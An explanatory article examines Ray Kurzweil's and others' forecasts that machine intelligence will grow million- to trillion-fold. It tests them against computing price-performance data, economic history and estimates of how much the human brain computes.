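# Claims that machine intelligence will grow a trillion-fold by 2100, and how they are measured

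## The claim and what it could mean

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author who works at Google, has forecast since about 2000 that machine intelligence will exceed human intelligence this century by a factor of a million, a billion, trillions or, in the boldest version, trillions of trillions. He calls this machine intelligence *nonbiological intelligence*, meaning all thinking done by machines, including machines joined to human brains. The factors are nearly always ratios of computing power. Kurzweil estimates the human brain's computing power in operations per second (an operation is one elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers), projects the same figure for machines in some later year, and divides the machine figure by the brain figure.

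A trillion-fold rise by 2100 is a round figure for this family of forecasts, not a quotation from any of the texts below. A trillion is 10¹², or twelve *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten). Whether computers could gain another twelve orders of magnitude depends on engineering, money and physics. It is a separate and harder question whether intelligence would rise along with them, because it is not obvious what "a trillion times" more intelligence would mean.

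### The forecasts

In an early version of the claim, Kurzweil wrote in Psychology Today's *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think* that by "the close of the next century" machine thinking would be "trillions of trillions of times more powerful" than biological thinking. He presumably meant the twenty-first century, although the article came out in February 2000. The article also applies the word "trillion-fold" to a human brain with implants made of blood-cell-sized robots, but Kurzweil gave no date for this.

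Two years later he gave a much earlier date in the journal *Partisan Review*. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he said nonbiological intelligence was "about a million times less powerful than biological" and expected it to overtake biological intelligence in the 2020s. He predicted that machines would be "trillions of times more powerful" by 2040, 2045 or 2050.

His best-known book, *The Singularity Is Near*, returned to the longer horizon. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), predicts that by the end of the century the nonbiological part of our intelligence will be "trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human ..." The Singularity is his name for a period of technical change too fast for unenhanced people to follow. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, dated it to 2045 and predicted that the nonbiological intelligence created that year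 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence of 2005.

The 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, gives a smaller number for the same year. In its introduction, Kurzweil writes that people will merge with AI around 2045 and so gain "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us". The publisher's cover text refers to intelligence instead of computational power, promising "enhancing our intelligence a millionfold". Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* reports that Kurzweil himself also made the claim about intelligence, telling The Guardian that it will grow a million times by 2045.

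The drop from a billion to a million may not mean the claim has weakened, since the 2005 figure compares a year's new machines with all of humanity, and the 2024 figure compares enhanced people with their own biology.

The heads of AI companies now make related claims, with smaller ratios and nearer dates. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively" by 2030 or 2031, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Later that year, in The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he said this may happen within five years. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a summit in India that data centres could hold "more of the world's intellectual capacity" than everything outside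 them by the end of 2028.

Neither Altman nor Musk named a unit of measurement. According to Outlook Business, Altman's supporting example was that AI systems had gone from struggling with high-school mathematics to doing research-level mathematics. That is evidence of better thinking, but "more of the world's intellectual capacity" sounds like a total across many thinkers, and he did not explain how he got from one to the other. Musk has also moved his dates later. Fortune (2024) reported his guess that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", which was 2025. At Davos, just after that date, he said it might happen by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027.

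### More powerful than what?

A ratio needs something on the bottom, and these forecasts use at least three different things.

If the baseline is one human brain, trillion-fold growth means computing equal to a trillion brains, or about 125 times the present human population of about eight billion. If Musk is right about 2031, and if "smarter than all of humanity" means matching everyone's brains in operations per second (he did not say that it did), reaching a trillion brains would then take only about seven more doublings.

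If the baseline is all human brains combined rather than a single brain, the target rises by nearly ten orders of magnitude. In 2005, Kurzweil's usual figure for one brain was 10¹⁶ calculations per second. At that rate, a trillion times one brain is 10²⁸ calculations per second, and a trillion times all human brains is 8 × 10³⁷.

Kurzweil's wording does not always make clear whether he meant one human brain or all of them. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* he mentions the calculations per second "in the human brain" just before he gives the ratio, which suggests a single brain. But he also writes there that biological intelligence "will dominate" for now, which makes more sense as a statement about totals. The 2002 forecast does not agree with his later one on either reading. The later figure is a billion times all human intelligence in 2005, when about 6.5 billion people were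 alive, which equals 6.5 × 10¹⁸ brains. The 2002 forecast, for about the same year, is roughly a million times smaller than that if it refers to one brain, and some thousands of times larger if it refers to all brains.

The third possibility is to compare machines with earlier machines instead of brains. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil compared a mobile phone with the building-sized IBM computer he had shared as a student at MIT. The phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, so a dollar bought a billion times as much computation, and he expected another billion-fold gain within 25 years. Ratios like this are the easiest to check because they need no assumption about neurons, but they don't measure how close a machine is to a human being. A machine a trillion times as powerful as today's would be a trillion times as powerful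 as a person only if today's machines already matched a person.

The numerator of the ratio also varies. It can be all the machines in the world, the machines of one year, or a single person with implants. Often it is the computing that a fixed sum of money buys. In Psychology Today, Kurzweil expected $1,000 of computing to match one human brain by 2020 and all human brains on Earth combined by 2050. Turning that into a forecast about the world also requires an estimate of how much the world will spend on computing.

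### Faster, more numerous or better

Even if both the top and bottom of the ratio are settled, the claim's meaning depends on what the extra power does. The first possibility is that it makes thinking faster. According to Kurzweil, the connections between neurons handle about 200 transactions a second, at least a million times slower than electronics. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours would get through a year of thought in about 32 seconds. That speedup is worth considering, but a trillion-fold speedup isn't possible for anything the size of a brain. A trillion times 200 is 2 × 10¹⁴ steps a second, and light travels only about a seven-hundredth of a millimetre during one such step, so the parts could not communicate at that pace.

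The extra power could instead be spread across a trillion minds, each about as fast and as able as a person. Musk reasons this way about robots. He said at the World Economic Forum that economic output is the average productivity per robot times the number of robots. International Business Times' *5 Wild Tech Predictions Elon Musk Says Will Reshape The World* reports that in September 2026 he forecast well over a billion humanoid robots within ten years, each perhaps five times as productive as a human, and together "more productive than all humans combined". His formula measures the quantity of work, so a billion robots that each stack shelves five times as fast as a person would satisfy it without being remarkably intelligent.

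Then there is thinking that is better in kind, the sort that solves a problem which no number of ordinary people would solve in any amount of time. Most readers probably take "a trillion times more intelligent" in this sense, and operations per second say least about it. A rate of 10²⁸ operations per second describes a trillion human-speed minds, or a million minds running a million times faster, or a very large machine running a bad program. Kurzweil has never claimed that the hardware is enough. Matching the brain's processing power is "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence, he wrote in Psychology Today, and by 2005 Kurzweil thought that informed observers had mostly accepted his hardware forecast and that the controversy had moved to the algorithms. His multipliers nevertheless come from the hardware side alone. (Whether "better" has the kind of scale on which one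 can multiply at all is a question for the theory of measurement.)

### What counts as computing power

Operations per second is a loose unit because a chip's speed depends on the length of the numbers it handles. The number of bits, or binary digits, used to store a number is its *precision*. As a rule of thumb, halving the bits doubles the operations per second. Scientific computing has traditionally used 64-bit *floating-point* numbers, a format like scientific notation with some bits for the digits and some for the exponent. FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second. AI can use 16, 8 or, more recently, 4 bits. Nvidia's H100, which analysts often use as a benchmark for other chips, does about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit ones.

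If a growth record starts with 64-bit arithmetic and ends with 4-bit arithmetic, a factor of about sixteen in its growth comes purely from using shorter numbers (four halvings). That is a little over one of the twelve orders of magnitude in a trillion-fold increase. Only two more halvings are possible, because a number needs at least one bit. Comparisons with the brain are even harder, because Kurzweil counts an event at a connection between two neurons as a "calculation", and there is no agreed way to convert such events into 16-bit multiplications.

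The *compute stock*, the total power of all chips in existence at one time, differs from the power that factories add in a year. Kurzweil's billion-fold figure for 2045 divides an annual addition by a stock (all living brains). While growth is fast, the stock is about two or three times the annual addition, which is a small difference beside a trillion-fold increase. If no chip ever retires, the newest year's chips make up 31% (0.45 ÷ 1.45) of a stock that grows 45% a year, and half of one that doubles every year. The distinction matters more once growth slows, because a constant output of chips still raises the stock every year until retirements equal production.

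Rates also differ from totals. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to create a model, and *inference compute* is the total the finished model uses on a task. Both are totals rather than rates per second, although the same chips can be used for training and inference. If 100,000 H100-class chips ran at full speed for 100 days of training (real ones fall well short of this), their combined rate would be 10²⁰ operations per second, equal to 10,000 brains at Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶. They would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations in total, or about ninety times the 9.5 × 10²⁴ that one brain would perform at that rate in its first thirty years.

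Very roughly, more training compute makes a model better, and more inference compute lets it run faster or in more copies. The two effects overlap, because a model often gives a better answer when it uses more inference compute on a problem.

### How fast is a trillion-fold?

A trillion-fold rise takes log₂(10¹²) = 12 ÷ 0.301 ≈ 39.9 doublings. The doubling time is the number of years available divided by 39.9, and the yearly growth factor is 10 to the power of 12 ÷ years. The table shows these calculations for the trillion-fold figure and for three of Kurzweil's forecasts. Two of those forecasts are ratios to human intelligence, so their total rise also includes the millionfold growth from his 2002 starting point to the human level.

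| Rise | Period | Doublings | One doubling every | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-fold (10¹²) | 2000–2100 | 39.9 | 30 months | 32% |
| Trillion-fold (10¹²) | 2026–2100 | 39.9 | 22 months | 45% |
| Billion-fold per dollar (10⁹), 2009 interview | 2009–2034 | 29.9 | 10 months | 129% |
| A million times below to a trillion times above (10¹⁸), 2002 forecast | 2002–2050 | 59.8 | 10 months | 137% |
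| A million times below to a trillion trillion times above (10³⁰), 2005 forecast | 2002–2100 | 99.7 | 12 months | 102% |

A trillion-fold rise by 2100 is a cautious forecast by Kurzweil's standards. He wrote in 2005 that the power of information technologies was doubling about every year. At that pace a trillion-fold rise takes forty years, so one that began in 2026 would be complete around 2066.

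Over 74 years, small differences in the growth rate greatly change the total. Growth of 32% a year from 2026, instead of 45%, would produce a rise of about 760 million-fold by 2100, roughly 1,300 times smaller than a trillion-fold one. Forecasting the end of the century from a growth rate therefore requires knowing the rate accurately and having a reason to think it will hold throughout.

Kurzweil's end-of-century figure fits yearly doubling quite well, but his figure for 2050 is too high to fit. Yearly doubling from a million times below in 2002 gets to about 280 million times above by 2050, thousands of times short of "trillions". To reach trillions by then, the doubling time has to shrink, and Kurzweil holds that it does. In *The Six Epochs* he calls this "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth also grows exponentially, and his example is the amount of computing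 that a dollar buys.

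## How the forecast was calculated from the falling price of computing

Kurzweil derived his double exponential in a 2001 essay and again, with small changes, in an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. Both versions track *price-performance*, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. He usually uses $1,000, adjusted for inflation.

### The model

The appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), has three variables. V is the computing power that a unit of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

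V = c₁W

He also assumes that computers help people to design better computers, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Because W grows in proportion to its own size, it grows exponentially, as W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). V grows at the same exponential rate, so both have a fixed doubling time so far.

To make growth speed up, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that the world spends on computing, and assumes that N grows exponentially too: N = c₃e^(c₄t). The growth of knowledge now depends on spending as well as on what each dollar buys:

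dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The solution has an exponential inside an exponential, W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)], and its doubling time shrinks as long as spending rises. Computing that doubles every year grows a billion-fold in 30 years. In the interview *Kurzweil, Ray*, Kurzweil shortened this to 25 years because the doubling time itself shrinks.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that knowledge grows in direct proportion to computing power, so that improvements never get harder to find. Kurzweil thinks this is conservative, because separate inventions multiply each other's effects. If knowledge grew only with the square root of computing power, the model without spending would give growth proportional to t², which is not exponential, and the model with exponentially rising spending would give a plain exponential. Kurzweil also considers steeper laws, under which knowledge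 becomes infinite at a finite date. He rejects them because matter and energy seem to be finite, and because a double exponential matches his data.

Those data are the speeds and prices of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, fitted this formula to them, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

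For $1,000, the formula gives one calculation every 28 hours in 1900, about 2.5 billion a second in 2000, and 10¹⁶ a second in 2023. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and eight months in 2045. By 2100 the formula gives 10⁵⁸ calculations per second, which is far above even the forecast of "trillions of trillions", so that forecast can't have come from just extending the curve to the end of the century.

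### From $1,000 to a billion humanities

Kurzweil estimates that 10¹⁶ calculations per second are enough to reproduce what all the regions of one human brain do, and that simulating every connection would take 10¹⁹. He multiplies the lower figure by the human population, rounded to 10¹⁰, to get 10²⁶ calculations per second for humanity.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, pieced together the argument for 2045 from the main text of the book. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, it goes like this:

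- The world spends more than $10¹¹ a year on computing, and this will rise to $10¹² by 2030.
- In the early 2030s $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶, or one humanity.
- In the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. Each year's new machines will then add 10³⁵, or a billion humanities.

Kurzweil holds that the early 2030s will not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough to count as a Singularity, and that the mid-2040s will.

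The main text and the appendix are not quite consistent. In the appendix, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ around 2049, and the formula gives only 2.4 × 10²⁴ for 2045. At that price, a trillion dollars buys 24 million humanities, about one-fortieth of a billion. The two also differ on spending, since the appendix puts world spending on computing at about a trillion dollars a year already in 2005.

AI Impacts mainly objects that the argument doesn't explain why a billion is the turning point. A billion humanities might be an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should have happened. But if computing power is what matters, adding one humanity's worth every year in the early 2030s should be disruptive too. Kurzweil gives no reason why it would not be, so the 2045 date depends on a threshold he chose.

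AI Impacts also notes the mismatch between a year's production and a stock, but expects it to matter little. Kurzweil's inference from computing power to superiority is a more serious problem. He argues that machines are more accurate than brains and can always run at full capacity. AI Impacts replies that having some advantages does not make a machine better overall.

### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy one brain's worth of computing, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, around 2023. That date has passed, so the forecast can be checked against prices.

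The most useful prices come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips and models. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold by the money that buyers spent on them. To compare chips that use different number formats, it multiplied operations per second by the bits in each number. A dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ of these bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025, in 2025 dollars. Multiplying by 1,000 and dividing by the number of bits gives roughly what $1,000 bought at each precision:

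| Precision | Operations per second for $1,000, early 2023 | Operations per second for $1,000, end of 2025 | Price of 10¹⁶ at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 8.8 × 10¹³ | $114,000 |
| 8-bit | 7.0 × 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | $57,000 |
| 4-bit | – | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | $29,000 |

(The 4-bit entry for 2023 is blank because the H100, the main AI chip of that year, gains no speed from 4-bit numbers. The table also assumes that halving the bits exactly doubles the speed, which is only roughly true of real chips.)

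In early 2023, $1,000 bought about 290 times less computing power at 16-bit precision than Kurzweil estimated for the human brain, and about 140 times less at 8-bit precision. Epoch's series has no figures yet for 2026. If its average growth has continued, $1,000 buys about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16 bits in October 2026, and 5 × 10¹⁴ at 4 bits. Kurzweil's formula gives about 10¹⁷ for 2026, so on that assumption the gap has widened.

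Some of this could be an artefact of the measure, because some of Epoch's choices favour the chips. Epoch uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which real programs do not reach, and leaves out the cost of the server around each chip. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a similar series for *GPUs* (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work), leaves out electricity and cooling as well.

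Other corrections favor Kurzweil's forecast. It was in 2001 dollars, each of which bought nearly twice as much as a 2025 dollar. Google's TPU v6e also gives about two and a half times as much computing per dollar as the average chip, though only because Epoch counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which excludes the large margin that Nvidia's customers pay. Even with both corrections, $1,000 at the end of 2025 bought about a twelfth of the computing he forecast, counting 8-bit operations. Gaming cards, which the series leaves out, can also be good value, but they are nowhere near a hundred times cheaper per operation.

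Kurzweil's forecast for 2000 onwards is higher because it assumes the simple calculations of neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. Without this assumed saving, his formula would have given about 10¹⁴ for 2023, fairly close to what AI chips delivered. But AI chips specialise in these calculations, so their prices already include any saving.

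At Epoch's average growth rate, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ operations per second in about 2034 at 4 bits, 2036 at 8 bits and late 2037 at 16 bits. That would be 11 to 15 years later than forecast.

### Eighty years of price trends

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that changing his estimate of the brain's computing capacity by orders of magnitude would "only shift the prediction by a relatively small number of years." Each factor of ten shifts it by three years at the pace his formula gives for 2023, but by nearly six at the pace Epoch AI has measured since then, so his argument holds only if growth is as fast as he thought.

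In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist William Nordhaus used data on well over 200 machines to estimate how fast the cost of computing had fallen in each decade. For later years, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The table compares both sets of results, and Epoch's newer chip-sales figures, with the doubling times from Kurzweil's formula at the middle of each period.

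| Period | Source | Measured doubling time of computing per dollar | Doubling time in Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | Nordhaus | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | Nordhaus | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | Nordhaus | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | Nordhaus | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | Nordhaus | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | Nordhaus | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |
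| 2006–2021 | Epoch AI, GPUs | 2.5 years | 1.0 years |
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI, AI chip sales | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |

The rows measure slightly different things. Nordhaus used changing benchmarks for whole computers, the GPU study used 32-bit arithmetic, and the newest figures adjust for precision. The differences between neighbouring rows may therefore not mean much, but the measured doubling times do not show the formula's steady acceleration. They lengthened until the 1980s, fell sharply, and lengthened again.

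Kurzweil published his formula just after the fastest stretch of growth in the record. His claim that computing power per dollar was doubling every year was about right for 1985 to 2000. He took this as a sign that growth was speeding up, which was reasonable given data that ended around 2000. But between 2006 and 2021 his formula rises about 27,000-fold, while doubling every 2.46 years gives 68-fold. That difference, a factor of about 390, is enough to account for the whole error in 2023.

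Epoch's newer figures cover just three years and one change of chip generation, which is too little to tell whether the acceleration has since resumed or growth has risen temporarily. They show growth of only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The average is 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

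The price record also counts against Kurzweil's explanation of the growth. In his model, the rate of improvement rises in proportion to spending. His fitted formula is consistent with that model only if spending grows by about 1.2% a year, but actual spending grew much faster. Nordhaus reports that computers, software and office equipment rose 23-fold as a share of the US capital stock, from 0.1% in 1945 to 2.3% in 2000, while the stock itself also grew. If the model were right, improvement should have been more than twenty times as fast in the late 1990s as in the late 1940s, but by Nordhaus's figures it was about a third faster. His model shows how a double exponential could arise, but Kurzweil's numbers come from the curve he fitted.

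Spending has risen much as he expected. Epoch's quarterly figures for AI chips add up to about $196 billion in 2025, while he allowed a trillion dollars a year for all computing by 2030.

If price-performance keeps growing at the measured rate of 49% a year, instead of following Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 will buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ 8-bit operations per second in 2045. A trillion dollars will then buy about four times the computing capacity of all human brains, rather than the billion times that Kurzweil calculated. The ends of Epoch's confidence interval give a little under one times that capacity and about 35 times.

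A trillion-fold rise by 2100 is much more plausible, because it doesn't require growth to accelerate. If the computing that a dollar buys grows by 49% a year for 74 years, it multiplies by 6.5 trillion, without any increase in spending. But at 36% a year, it multiplies by only about eight billion. At the GPU pace of 2006 to 2021, it multiplies by about a billion, and spending would have to rise a thousand-fold to reach a trillion.

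### The trillion-fold rise that has already happened

Computing has grown by this much before. Nordhaus compared modern computers with a person using pencil and paper, whose computing power he set at one unit. That person adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds.

Nordhaus found that machine speed improved on this baseline by a factor of 2.05 trillion between 1850 and 2006. The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of 7.1 trillion after inflation, and by 73 trillion relative to wages. His abstract gives the overall range as 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), an earlier draft, gave a range of 1 trillion to 5 trillion since 1900. The choice of starting year and deflator can therefore change the result by more than a factor of ten, though every version is in the trillions.

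Linking one benchmark to the next could easily have produced a ratio this large by accident, since early machines only added and modern ones run programs for chess or fluid dynamics, so Nordhaus checked it with a direct test. A colleague timed a personal computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions and found it 470 billion times as fast as manual calculation. The figure for the same computer in the linked index was 410 billion. The data from before 1945 are weaker, with estimates for the same machine differing by as much as a factor of three, but that is a small error in a ratio of trillions. Nearly all of the rise came after 1945, as the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were only about ten times better than a skilled clerk.

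By Nordhaus's measure, machines in 2006 were already about two trillion times more powerful than a person, while Kurzweil still rated them below a single human brain. The two men scored humans very differently. Nordhaus's rough conversion is 475 of his units to one FLOP/s, which puts his clerk at about 0.002 FLOP/s. Kurzweil's figure for the same clerk's brain is about five billion billion times higher, because he counts events at the connections between neurons, whereas Nordhaus counts finished sums.

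Nordhaus estimates that American workers had about a thousandth of a unit of computer power for each hour worked in 1900, about one unit by the middle of the century, and about a trillion by 2005, equal in raw arithmetic to the help of a trillion clerks. Workers' output did not rise a trillion-fold, and Nordhaus writes that the growth in computing power does not imply a matching rise in economic welfare. He argues that as calculation became cheaper, people probably used it for less and less valuable things, so the value of each additional calculation fell about as fast as its price. Computers were also a tiny part of the economy's equipment until late in the twentieth century, which limited how much even very fast improvement could add.

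*Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* describes a consensus among economists that information technology, which includes communications and software as well as computers, was the foundation of the revival in American growth in the 1990s. The rise in computing power also made new kinds of work possible. Nordhaus mentions medical imaging and climate models, which no number of clerks could have produced in time to be useful. He therefore suspects that his index, if anything, understates the improvement. These examples give some support to the idea that enough extra speed can amount to a difference in kind, but in each case people also had to work out what the machine should do and write the program.

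### Does software keep up?

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil in MIT Technology Review. They said the Singularity would not arrive by 2045, because running the same software on faster hardware does not make it intelligent. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three possible routes to the missing software from their argument: understanding the brain scientifically, copying it, or building an equivalent from scratch.

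Allen and Greaves thought all three would be slow. Brain science advances irregularly, and they described a "complexity brake", in which the more researchers learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. Copying the brain would not avoid this problem, because a copy works only if its makers know how the parts behave. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compared copying a brain to simulating a bird's flight, which takes more than a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy. They expected building from scratch to be slow because they thought AI research was far from its goal and not improving exponentially.

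Kurzweil (2011) complained in his reply, *Kurzweil Responds*, that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*. He said he had written the book partly to answer the criticism that "software is stuck in the mud". In it, he argues that knowledge of the brain is also growing exponentially. He claims that brain scanners double their resolution every year, that databases of scans and models double about as often, and that working models of brain regions follow soon after the data. He concludes that the software for human-level intelligence will be ready by the end of the 2020s.

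Kurzweil's figures show the doubling of inputs, such as scanner resolution and stored data. They do not test Allen's complexity brake, which is a claim about how little understanding each new input yields. AI Impacts finds the same weakness in both arguments. Kurzweil never measures software progress in a way that would show whether the software will arrive in time, and Allen gives only a qualitative impression that progress is slow and the distance long.

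Since 2011 most of the progress has come by the third route, from which Allen and Greaves expected little. Developers built today's AI systems by training large neural networks on text and other data. They did this without a detailed understanding of the brain, so the complexity brake, mainly an argument about brain science, did not stop them. They also did not need the brain scans on which Kurzweil's book relied. His 2001 essay, however, had also suggested training neural networks and having computers read all the world's literature, which is close to what happened. Cheaper computing clearly helped, but developers were improving their methods during the same years, so the success of these systems does not by itself show how much of the gain came from the hardware.

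## Estimates of how much the human brain computes

Kurzweil's ratios divide by the number of operations the human brain performs per second. Researchers have to infer this number because, unlike a chip's, it can't be looked up, and their estimates depend heavily on how much of the brain's biology they think matters. Published estimates range from about 10¹² operations per second to 10⁴³, the highest being for a simulation that tracks individual molecules.

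Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He interviewed more than 30 experts, mostly neuroscientists. The report estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform, given the right software. His examples include writing a working program within an hour from an English description, and reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week. Only the inputs and outputs count, so a machine could pass without being conscious or working like a brain. Carlsmith also assumes that the machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough, which real machines often can't.

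He tried four methods. One adds up the computation needed to model the brain's cells. Another takes the computation machines use to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. A third works from the brain's energy supply, and the fourth from how fast information moves within the brain.

### Counting the signals between neurons

Neurons are the brain's main signalling cells. A neuron "fires" by sending a brief electrical pulse, or *spike*, down a long fibre to its *synapses*, the junctions where it meets other neurons. At each synapse the spike usually releases chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the receiving neuron. If the voltage gets high enough, that neuron fires too.

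Simulating all the chemistry in these cells would take far too much computation to be practical. Carlsmith argues that a model only has to reproduce the signals that the cells send to other cells, because events inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing those signals.

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons (the best count is 86 billion), each with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, which makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. The average firing rate is less certain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates use rates of 10 to 100. Those rates may be too high as averages, because electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells and each spike uses energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the energy supply of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, allows an average of about 0.16 spikes a second per neuron. At 1.8 spikes a second, the cortex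 would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike a second, which means that between 10¹³ (10¹⁴ × 0.1) and 10¹⁵ (10¹⁵ × 1) spikes arrive at synapses every second.

In the simplest model, each signal that arrives at a synapse takes one operation, in which the computer adds a number representing the synapse's strength to the voltage of the receiving neuron. The number needn't be very precise, since most studies find only a few bits of information in each synapse, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. For his high figure he allows 100 operations per signal. That covers the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 operations to follow the current through a synapse as it rises and fades over 20 milliseconds, and leaves a margin for anything the simple model omits. The total for the synapses is then 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

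The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, so this might look like a minor item. But a neuron rarely fires, and a simulation may have to check its voltage every millisecond whether it fires or not, which roughly cancels the difference in numbers. The cost depends on the model:

| Model of one neuron | Operations | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
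|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's two-equation model | 13 every millisecond | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track ions crossing the cell's membrane | 120 every 0.1 milliseconds | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep neural network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 20 million every millisecond | 2 × 10²¹ |

Carlsmith takes the first three rows as his range, again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. He expects many computational neuroscientists to consider the Hodgkin–Huxley equations more detailed than necessary.

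Learning is one of the things he is least sure about, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. Many of the changes involved are slow. In adult mice, for instance, only 3 to 5% of the tiny spines that hold synapses appear or disappear in two weeks. The most common training method for artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. He allows up to 100 operations per spike at a synapse for learning, which is within the same range as before.

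Other parts of the brain also carry signals, including hormone-like *neuropeptides* that drift between cells, and *glia*, cells that biologists long regarded as mere support for neurons. Carlsmith accepts that several of these matter, but he doubts that they would add much to the total computation. Neuropeptides spread slowly and affect whole groups of cells. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only 3% of the energy that a neuron does, which suggests that glia don't do most of the computing.

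Adding together the computation for synapses, firing and learning would at most triple the total, which hardly matters with uncertainties this large, so the estimate stays at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. It depends heavily on counting a synapse's operations only when a spike arrives. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that requires 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one operation per update, so the lowest estimate from this method equals the top of Carlsmith's range.

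### Merkle's and Kurzweil's versions

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle had tried three methods thirty years earlier, in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). He first multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 impulses a second and got 10¹⁶ synapse operations a second. He then scaled up from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and got 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second.

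His third method was based on the brain's energy use. Nerve fibres with a fatty coating pass an impulse along in jumps of about a millimetre, and at each jump the membrane discharges and recharges like a small capacitor. With a capacitance of 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and a voltage of 0.11 volts, each jump takes ½ × 0.11² × 9 × 10⁻¹³, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The brain runs on about 25 watts. Merkle assumed that 10 of those go into useful signalling, which is enough for 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second. To convert jumps into synapse operations, he estimated the distance between synapses. A person can recognise an image in a tenth of a second, and in that time a signal crosses at most 100 synapses and travels perhaps 100 millimetres. That makes one synapse per millimetre, so the brain performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ synapse operations a second.

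Merkle concluded that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations a second. Much like Kurzweil, he forecast that a desktop computer built with mature nanotechnology would carry out 10²⁵ operations a second and, with suitable software, have the abilities of "a billion to a trillion human beings". Dividing 10²⁵ by the two ends of his range for the brain gives a trillion and a billion, so the thousandfold spread in his forecast matches his uncertainty about the brain. The division also mixes units, because the computer's 10²⁵ operations are those of single logic gates, and even adding two 8-bit numbers takes dozens of those.

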